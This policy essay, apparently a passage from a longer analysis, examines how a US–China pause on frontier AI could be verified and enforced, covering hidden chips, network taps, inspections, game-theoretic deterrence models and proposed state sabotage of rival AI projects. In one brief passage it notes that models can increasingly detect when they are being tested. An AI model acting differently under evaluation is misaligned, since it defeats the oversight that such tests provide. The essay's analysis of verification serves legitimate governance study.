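Plan A includes a scenario in which the count misses some chips. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that his team imagined a Chinese project beneath a hydroelectric power station, then calculated how much power it would need and how fast it could work. The project has computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the hidden share is a quarter of one percent. Smugglers have probably already moved more chips than that into China.

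About half of the 200 million chips would be doing AI research and development, so the hidden project would have a two-hundredth of the research compute. How much this slows the project depends on how much progress relies on compute. The table shows how long the project would need to match one year of unrestricted work by the 100 million research chips, under three simple rules. The last column uses 1.5 million hidden chips, the AI Futures Project's median estimate of what China could divert, before allowing for the chance of detection.

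| If research speed rises | 500,000 hidden chips | 1.5 million hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| **In proportion to compute** | 200 years | 67 years |
| **With the square root of compute** | 14 years | 8 years |
| **With the cube root of compute** | 6 years | 4 years |

The AI Futures Project uses a more detailed model, but its estimate of more than ten years is close to the one the square-root rule gives. If compute matters less than the rule assumes, the hidden project becomes dangerous well before Plan A's restart in 2040.

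Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a small cluster could reach superintelligence within two years should also expect today's companies, with hundreds of times as much compute, to get there within months if nobody stops them. This is a good argument for an agreement, but it doesn't make the agreement easier to verify.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem. The table assumes that a chip is as useful in the last year as in the first. If researchers kept cutting the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year, the total cut over five years would be 243-fold. The hidden project could then do with 500,000 chips what had taken 100 million at the start. To prevent this, Plan A restricts new algorithms and lets declared compute grow instead, since a hidden project can copy a published idea but not a data center. Astral Codex Ten concedes that no agreement between distrustful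 governments could work once dangerous AI needed only the hardware of a university laboratory.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Once inspectors have found a data center, they have to distinguish training from inference, which is the ordinary use of a finished model. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, while inference only reads them. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the same chips can do either. Power readings and other outward signs may reveal a difference, but Scher and Thiergart doubt they would be reliable against a government trying to disguise its work.

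The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers, which is inference, and a program grades them. The developer then uses the grades to adjust the weights. An inspector who confirmed that a model was only answering questions would still need to know whether the answers were going to customers or being used to train its successor.

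Four methods could help, and they make very different demands on the data center's owner.

| | What it reveals | What the owner exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On-site inspection** | How many chips there are and whether they stay | The building and its equipment | Available now |
| **Sampled re-running** | Whether the chips did the work that the owner declared | Samples of code, data and models, inside a sealed system | Pilots in 2026; Plan A's designers expect one to two years |
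| **Limits on connections** | That chips cannot exchange data fast enough for efficient large-scale training | Almost nothing about the work itself | Minor changes to existing equipment |
| **Features built into chips** | Whether a chip's activity matches its declared task | Little, if both sides trust the device | Under two years for one retrofit design, by a 2024 estimate |

**On-site inspection** is the fallback for the other verification methods. Scher and Thiergart argue that visits can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. If inspectors can't verify remotely what a set of chips is doing, they can at least confirm in person that the chips are switched off. Visits also involve the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because an inspector who checks the chips also learns about the building's defenses.

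In **sampled re-running**, inspectors check a random sample of a data center's records, much as tax auditors do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps, devices that copy or measure passing data, on every cable between the chips and the outside world. Each tap would compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The owner would keep the data, and inspectors would keep the fingerprints. Later the inspectors would pick records at random, and the owner would have to produce the matching data for checking.

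*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* adds a step in which a separate computer with no outside connection repeats the sampled work and compares the results with the record. The designers want a system that owners could quickly add to existing data centers and that doesn't need a chip both governments have to trust. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents, may later replace this step, but they are not mature enough yet.

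Inspectors can keep their workload small by checking a random sample of records. If they check one in every 1,000, an owner who falsified 1,000 records would have a 37 percent chance of escaping detection, and one who falsified 5,000 would have less than a 1 percent chance. Each record must cover only a small amount of work, or a few false records could conceal a lot of it.

A successful check proves only that the owner described the work correctly. Somebody still has to read the program and decide whether the agreement allows it. The computer that repeats the work also has to hold the owner's code, and perhaps customers' messages. Smuggling an entire model out through a slow connection would take a long time, but a valuable training method might fit in a few lines.

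The equipment would be cheap compared with the chips. Cankaya (2026) estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at a data center's outer boundary would cost less than 0.01 percent of what the site costs. Tapping the connections between the chips inside would be harder because far more data flows there. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that Plan A's whole system would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, then perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center.

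**Limits on connections** would slow training rather than recognize it. Chips training a model together must keep sharing updates to it, while a conversation with a user needs only text to go in and out. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else.

Limiting the speed of connections between chips could make training a large model impractically slow while still letting the chips send and receive text. If a model has a trillion weights and an update uses one byte for each, sending one full update at 10 megabytes a second takes about 28 hours, and sending 10,000 takes more than 30 years. The same connection could carry millions of words of text every second. This is the least intrusive way to check what chips can do, because inspectors would not need to see any code. Any fixed limit would need regular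 revision, however, because researchers keep finding ways to train with smaller and less frequent updates, and models that handle video need faster connections than those that handle text.

**Features built into chips** could eventually check the chips' work directly. One design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts a secure processor beside the AI chip. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared task, or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Persuading both governments to trust the same device would be difficult, because each would suspect the other of hiding a backdoor in it. Several of the 2026 designs avoid this problem by requiring each government to trust only its own checking equipment.

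### How close the equipment is

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes two early tests. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing operates a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks, controls the test plan, and publishes its failures too. Both are useful, but a rack holds a tiny fraction of the chips in a frontier data center.

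Training is also harder to verify than inference. In a discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, its author calls the two "different beasts" and suggests starting with inference. Until training checks are ready, inspectors would audit models after developers had finished training them. This order works better for MIRI's draft, which bans most training, than for Plan A, which would let training continue under supervision.

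*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still concludes that, with a serious effort, governments could verify rules on data centers within a few years. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, similarly concludes from the nuclear record that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have managed. Both conclusions depend on governments starting this work before they need to verify an agreement. The nuclear powers had barely started theirs when their test ban talks began in 1958. An AI agreement signed at the end of 2026 would have to rely at first on inspectors, cameras and switched-off chips.

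### Looking for forbidden research

MIRI's draft would also prohibit research into better training methods, which is harder to check because the research needs so little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The analysis found that developers could have produced about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. MIRI's draft lets people keep up to 16 of these chips without declaring them, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight.

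Small experiments have limits, however, because many ideas that work on a few chips fail on thousands, and some of the most important ideas help mainly at large scale. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. That is some reassurance, but an agreement meant to last for decades would have to survive even a single advance that doesn't depend on scale.

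Because AI development needs large-scale computing, inspectors could review the code for all training on declared clusters and look for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory might still make a discovery, but it could not use it on the largest machines without revealing it. Automating the review could protect the owner's secrets. The review would not cover training on hidden chips.

Scher lists 28 possible verification methods. Those aimed at people are the easiest to start, because perhaps only tens of thousands of researchers could advance frontier AI, and a secret project would need to recruit some of them.

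- **Whistleblowers** can reveal a project that no satellite would find, and protecting them exposes no trade secrets of companies that comply. The American securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for informants and their families.
- **Interviews** can test whether researchers' accounts agree. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff. A government official might sit in to prevent misconduct, which could also discourage honest answers.
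- **Resident auditors** would work full time in the organizations most able to break the rules, as American nuclear inspectors have at every power plant since 1978. METR's team at Anthropic is a small step in this direction, but a treaty's auditors would probably include people from a rival country, so companies would have much more to fear from leaks.
- **Automated code review** would have an AI system read a company's code and report only possible violations. It would expose less than a human auditor, but inspectors would have to confirm that it saw all the code and that nobody had fooled it.

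Governments could introduce whistleblower protection and interviews immediately, while reliable automated checks need more development. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering the best ways to find a secret project. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so, and the right is of little help if governments consider it too provocative to use.

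Scher guesses that outlawing frontier research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of the earlier level. This figure is speculative, and it is most plausible for companies and universities, which have a lot to lose by breaking the law. It is less plausible for a government project, which the government would protect.

Automated research weakens verification methods that rely on monitoring people. A project that uses AI models instead of human researchers has fewer employees who might report it, and it can copy models instead of recruiting staff. It would need only chips and a sufficiently capable model, so verification would again depend on whether inspectors had found the chips. But monitoring AI models raises fewer privacy objections than monitoring human researchers. Companies already screen requests to their models and could also screen for forbidden AI research,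 but they would struggle to prove to a foreign inspector that the screening covered every conversation.

These powers could also do harm in countries that comply with a halt. Scher warns that governments might use them to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. That danger is greatest with searches and the monitoring of employees' devices, and least with whistleblower protection.

### Whether anyone can measure a speed limit

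Amodei cites the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model for the speed limit he hopes to agree on with China. SALT capped the number of missiles, which satellites could count. The New Indian Express objects that nobody can count a rate of self-improvement, and that a speed limit would need "a speedometer nobody has built".

Compute is the most obvious input to limit. Kokotajlo has suggested that companies might have to devote 80 percent of their compute to customers and only 20 percent to research and development. Inspectors could try to verify that split with the same tools that distinguish training from inference. But when methods improve, the same 20 percent produces faster progress. Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on inputs.

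Another approach is to test models every few months to see how much they have improved. Developers could withhold their best models from the tests, and models can increasingly detect tests. The two governments would also have to agree on how much improvement was too much, and one score may not measure progress in both biology and programming.

These difficulties favor a full stop, which is easier to check than a slowdown. If an agreement bans all large training runs, finding one proves a violation. Any unexplained gain in ability is also a reason to investigate, whereas under a slowdown both sides expect gains and can argue about their size. Nuclear negotiators faced a similar measurement problem in 1960, when they discussed a magnitude limit on tests, but the complete ban on atmospheric tests in 1963 avoided it.

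A halt is simpler to check than a pacing rule, but each exception reduces that advantage. MIRI's draft would still allow some training, so inspectors would have to judge what the resulting models could do. Pacing rules can also be simple to check if they are based on dates rather than rates, as Anthropic's 14-day wait is.

A slowdown that lets data centers keep growing also leaves inspectors less time to catch a violation. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, warns that a company or country could suddenly turn years of accumulated chips and forbidden algorithms to building superintelligence, and might succeed within a week, too soon for a monthly audit to catch it. Kokotajlo proposes publishing the activity logs of training data centers as they are produced, so rival companies and governments can spot a violation immediately. This would give the fastest warning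 of any method here, but it would also reveal the most confidential information and cover only the chips that inspectors had already found.

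## What can hold a pause together when nobody can physically stop a cheat

Inspectors can report a violation but cannot stop it. If the United States or China caught the other training a forbidden model, it could not safely seize its rival's data centers. Its most direct response would be to start racing again. Gan's model of two competing countries can be used to work out when the threat of renewed racing is enough to keep both paused.

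### The threat to restart

The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table are based on each country valuing survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. If both advance or both pause, each can expect half the control, worth 2. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe would eliminate the value of survival and control but not these deductions. Its probability is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do.

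| | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if it is avoided | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 0.9 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| **A country advances while its rival pauses** | 0.8 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| **Both advance** | 0.6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| **A country pauses while its rival advances** | 0.8 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country that discovers a breakout in time does better by restarting than by waiting, so its rival has reason to believe the threat.

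The threat becomes less believable as racing becomes more dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe in a mutual race were above about 53 percent, with the other numbers unchanged, the injured country would do better to keep waiting. Gan also runs the model with the higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. The threat to restart is then not credible for the first 6.1 months, until safety research has made a race more survivable, and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. This is awkward for supporters of a pause, because those most convinced that racing is deadly have the least believable threat to resume it.

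### How much monitoring the threat needs

A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time and 1.0 if its rival does. A country that complies gets 2.5, so cheating has no advantage on average once the chance of discovery reaches 0.7 divided by 2.2, or about 32 percent.

The chance of discovering a secret program within the response window depends on how good the monitoring is and how long the window lasts. If monitoring would produce an average of *m* findings a month and the window is *w* months, the chance is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For this to reach 32 percent, *m* must be at least 0.383 divided by *w*. With a 12-month window, that is 0.0319 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

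Both countries must also be willing to accept the monitoring. In the model, it lowers each country's payoff by 27 times *m*. Pausing together gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than racing, so neither will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, which limits *m* to 0.0556. Deterring cheating requires an *m* of at least 0.383 divided by *w*, which equals that limit when the response window is 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the pause adds.

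Under these conditions, cheating is a bad bet even though it would often succeed. At the minimum level of monitoring, 68 percent of breakouts would not be discovered in time. Even with the most monitoring both countries would accept, a breakout with a 12-month window would escape timely discovery about half the time. A government that regards a single successful breakout as intolerable would want far more monitoring than it would accept in the model.

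### Why the response window shrinks

During the pause, neither country's models improve, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stood still. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower at first makes 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes.

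If the follower launched a secret program a year into the pause, it would start from the same models but with four times as many chips. In the model, quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of a country's own research and does not speed up learning from the leader. Even so, the catch-up time falls to 8.61 months, or to 5.74 months if the program starts two years into the pause.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
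|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| **6** | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| **12** | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The agreement can hold only until month 18.9, because the catch-up time then passes 6.89 months.

If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.45 months is enough and the agreement holds through month 31.8. The model stops there because its pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheat could not catch up before the planned restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries cannot reach an agreement at all.

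Plan A's pause would last five years, more than three times as long as 18.9 months, but the comparison is rough because Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, whereas Plan A's begins when AI matches the best human experts. By then, the United States and China would have spent years under the same rising ceiling and might be nearly equal, which makes a pause harder to sustain. Between equals, there is no gap to close, so whether the agreement holds depends on how long a secret lead must be to be decisive. If it must be 12 months, the agreement holds until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, the agreement can't start.

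### What the dates depend on

Gan chose most of the model's inputs for illustration and acknowledges having no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgments. The main example also holds the window for a breakout by the leader at 12 months. If growing compute shortens that window too, and a 12-month lead is decisive, the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

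The example also assumes that a country can restart the moment it learns of a violation. A one-month delay moves the last date to 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to 10.9. A dispute procedure as long as Iran's snapback, which took about 65 days, would therefore use up much of the pause's useful life. Governments would still want some procedure because, although the model treats every finding as true, real inspectors make mistakes, and a false alarm could restart the race.

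The most important assumption may be the definition of a decisive breakout. Gan treats the follower as having won if it passes a leader that is still paused, while the AI Futures Project estimated that a hidden Chinese project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader waits out all 36 months, restarts and still reaches top-expert AI first. The short window therefore applies only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for example because a country could use it to disable its rival's weapons.

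Negotiators could also slow the clock. If both countries agreed to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it, pausing would become safer and worth more to each of them, which in the example extends the agreement to month 25.5. Growth in compute drives the clock, so capping the number of chips would slow or stop it. Scher and colleagues also considered decommissioning existing chips and factories, after which a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided against it because people would lose the AI they already use.

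### Other penalties

Carrying out the threat to restart ends the pause, so governments would want something to try first.

| | Who could use it | How soon it would slow a cheat | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cutting off chips** | Countries that control part of the supply chain | Months to years | Moderate harm if agreed in advance, severe if not |
| **Trade penalties** | Large economies, preferably acting together | Months to years | Moderate harm |
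| **Public exposure** | Anyone with evidence | Only if others act on it | Little harm if the evidence is good |
| **Sabotage** | Governments with strong cyber or military forces | Days to weeks, but perhaps not for long | Severe harm |

### Cutting off chips

A country cannot quickly replace the best AI chips. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that chip supply chains are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years.

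But a cutoff affects only future deliveries, and a cheat would begin its breakout with chips it already had. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to only 13.3, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. On these numbers, keeping research methods secret delays the follower more than restricting chips does, which counts against Plan A's requirement that companies publish how they train their models.

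The threat of a cutoff also works only on a country that would otherwise receive chips, so the US threat to China weakens as chip sales there shrink. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and later allowed some under license. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that from December 2025 to May 2026 the United States approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million AI chips companies had asked to sell there, though approval did not mean delivery. By November 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

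Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centers in countries such as Singapore, which could buy the chips without an American license until November 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. A new rule then required licenses for five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. An agreement that relied on a chip cutoff would need similar rules for rented computing, or a cheat could move its work abroad.

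China already regards American chip controls as containment, so new controls would probably not persuade it that Washington wanted a fair pause. An agreement could make better use of chips by promising a regular supply and making each delivery depend on compliance. China would then have something to lose, and a late or canceled delivery would have a known cause. Like North Korea, China would also have to worry about the supplier defaulting.

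### Trade penalties and the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for using trade to hold an agreement together. It covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, which were used in fire extinguishers, because both damage the ozone layer. Industrial countries had to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

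Countries that stayed out faced trade limits. UNEP's *Article 4*, in its original text, required members to stop importing the listed gases from nonmembers within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members also had to list products containing the gases, such as refrigerators, and members that accepted the list would stop importing those products from nonmembers. A country outside the treaty could still make CFCs, but it would have fewer places to sell them as more countries joined.

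Poorer countries got easier terms. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay its cuts by ten years, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to help such countries pay for substitutes. Nearly every country eventually joined. The encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol* reports projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by 2040 across much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

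The Montreal Protocol had two advantages that an AI pause would lack. Chemical companies could stay in business by selling substitutes for CFCs. And a country that secretly made CFCs might earn some money, but it would not gain power over anyone else. Trade penalties can outweigh a modest commercial gain much more easily than they can outweigh the prospect of strategic control.

Trade penalties would also work slowly. Losing an export market hurts a factory over months or years, by which time an AI breakout might be over. The United States and China trade so much that either could hurt the other, but only by hurting itself too, and the country that had been cheated would have to decide whether to accept that harm before it knew how serious the violation was. Trade penalties therefore look more useful for persuading smaller countries to join than for stopping one of the two leaders from cheating.

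### Public exposure and the biological weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980, but some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and without access to the site nobody could settle the matter. A senior Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 described the program, and President Boris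 Yeltsin of Russia admitted it in 1992.

Exposure failed to stop the Soviet biological weapons program for more than a decade because the evidence was ambiguous and led to no penalty. The United States did not threaten to restart its own program, which it had ended in 1969 after judging biological weapons to be of little military use. Their limited usefulness also meant that the Soviet violation was not decisive, so the United States could be wrong about it for years without serious harm. Parties to an AI pause might have only months to correct such a mistake.

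Public exposure worked better under the ozone treaty. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions soon fell. Others could check the scientists' measurements. The culprits were apparently private companies, so the government could enforce the treaty without admitting any wrongdoing of its own.

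An AI agreement would probably see the same difference. A government told that one of its companies is breaking the rules can fine the company and thank whoever reported it, but a government running the forbidden project itself will deny the charge and look for the informant. The accuser may also hesitate to publish satellite images or intercepted messages, since they can reveal how it got them. Still, exposure does the least damage to an agreement that is otherwise working, and other governments will want to see evidence before they join in any penalty.

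### Threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that countries would sabotage a rival's project to stop it from building superintelligence, or from making any other aggressive bid for AI dominance. It proposes turning this threat into a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear superpower would attack because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, however, a country would attack before its rival's project succeeded, not in retaliation.

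The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and physical strikes, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The early steps would give the rival a chance to back down. This amounts to a physical blockade, and its supporters and critics disagree about whether it could work between great powers.

The first disagreement is over what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested that the trigger be thousands of AI agents conducting AI research without human help. David Abecassis, who also worked on the MIRI draft, replies in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that automation increases gradually, so a rival can advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that countries may not see each other's progress clearly.

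Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can be vague and still deter. They point out that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has tested this by taking down its power grid. But everyone would notice a power outage, whereas a research program that goes from 70 to 90 percent automated may look the same from outside.

Analysts also disagree about how much damage sabotage would do. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier data centers are too large and hot to hide underground easily and that most AI companies have lax security. Abecassis points out that a developer can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm built to destroy Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the United States and China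 often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them.

A delay might still be worth having. If sabotage delayed a cheat by three months, the compliant country would have three more months to restart. That makes sabotage more useful for gaining time than for deterrence, and several critics doubt that it would deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, observe that a country which gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push a rival toward safer methods and make it spend money on protection.

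A secret attack also makes it hard to tell who did it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether countries could identify an attacker and retaliate reliably, as nuclear deterrence requires. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not need this, because the prospect of losing the project is the deterrent. They may be right about deterrence, but a government that cannot explain a failure in its data center may blame its rival anyway.

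The greatest difficulty is that sabotage threats would make inspection harder. Hendrycks and Khoja see the threats as a path to cooperation, because wary rivals will not accept a halt without some way to stop violations, and the threat gives each side leverage to demand transparency. Abecassis finds this circular, since a country would need that transparency to know when to carry out the threat. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe makes the problem worse, because an inspector's list of every data center, its power supply and its guards is also a list of targets. A country that expects sabotage would have good reason to obstruct inspectors, as Iraq did.

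Sabotage could also start a wider war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would already make a crisis over Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made, more likely to become a war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this danger comes from the race and would exist without their proposal. That is a fair defense of MAIM as an alternative to an unrestricted race, but a weaker argument for adding sabotage threats to a negotiated pause, which would already have reduced the danger.

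### Making a lead less decisive

Countries could reduce the gains from a breakout rather than punish it. Two proposals from researchers at RAND take this approach. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain less from a conflict. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

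In Gan's figures for equal countries, an agreement can last until month 22.8 instead of 12.4 if a cheat needs a secret lead of 18 months instead of 12. A country might raise the required lead this much by protecting its power grid, weapons and communications against AI-assisted attacks, which it could do without its rival's permission and without accusing anyone of cheating. Nobody knows whether such defenses would hold against superintelligence, so they are more useful against a short lead than a long one.

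### Outsiders

An outsider to the agreement has promised nothing, so the parties cannot accuse it of cheating or threaten to withdraw benefits it never received. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped development but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the present frontier within a couple of years.

Besides withholding chips and chipmaking machines, members of the draft agreement would offer outsiders security and access to AI infrastructure if they joined, and would use diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans against those that refused. As a last resort, members could act to disrupt an outsider's AI project. The United States and China together would have far more power over a small outsider than either has over the other, so this threat would be more credible than one they made against each other. Carrying it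 out would also mean that two countries that already have frontier AI were forcibly preventing others from building it.

The New Indian Express places India third in the AI race and observes that every measure meant to slow China would also slow India. The ozone treaty dealt with a similar complaint by letting poorer countries keep increasing their use of CFCs for a decade. A pause could not easily let India keep training larger models for a decade, because that would create the competitor its members feared. The members could offer India generous use of existing models and chips to run them, but India might reasonably object to depending permanently on two foreign suppliers. A seat on the body that decides when to end the pause would give India some protection.

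### What would make a laggard stop

How much enforcement a pause needs depends on how badly each country wants to race. In the two-state model by Roussel and colleagues, from KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and Ruhr University Bochum, a state will pause alongside a pausing rival once it considers a loss of control costly enough. With a 15 percent risk from racing and little technical uncertainty, the formula for that threshold simplifies to:

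threshold = 5.2 × *W* × *P* − 1

*W* is the winner's advantage, from 0, when losing the race does not matter, to 1, when the winner takes everything. *P* is the rival's chance of winning if both states act alike. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, *W* is 1 and *P* is 0.5, which gives the threshold of about 1.6.

Chip controls give the leader more time to respond, as in Gan's model, but the formula implies that they also make the laggard harder to persuade. Suppose they widen the gap until the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning. The laggard's threshold for pausing rises to about 3.6, because the laggard has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. The leader now feels safe enough to pause once the cost exceeds about 1.4, even if its rival races. If the cost is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

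Lowering the winner's advantage, *W*, helps hold a pause together whether or not the rivals are equal. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for equal states drops from 1.6 to about 0.8. Sharing the benefits of AI or protecting the loser's security could lower *W*. Political leaders, however, have been telling each other that the winner's advantage is large. The New Indian Express quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", which implies that *W* is at its maximum.

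Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps a pause hold. Doubling the technical uncertainty in the model cuts the threshold for equal states to about 0.8, because neither can be confident that it would gain from racing. Rapid progress removes that doubt, which works against a pause, even if it also makes governments more afraid.

Roussel and colleagues believe that fear is growing. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023, and conclude that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people assume. This evidence shows growing concern, but not whether any government is worried enough to favour a moratorium. A government gives up far less by setting up a safety institute than by agreeing to a pause. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, so it has an interest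 in the conclusion.

If both governments were frightened enough to pause regardless of what the other did, the pause would need less enforcement. Their fear would weaken each side's threat to restart if the other cheated, but neither would have much reason to cheat.

Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more players to the model would narrow the conditions in which a pause makes sense, because each one is another rival that might not stop. The two leaders would therefore do better to bring in likely outsiders early, before those countries have frontier programs to give up.
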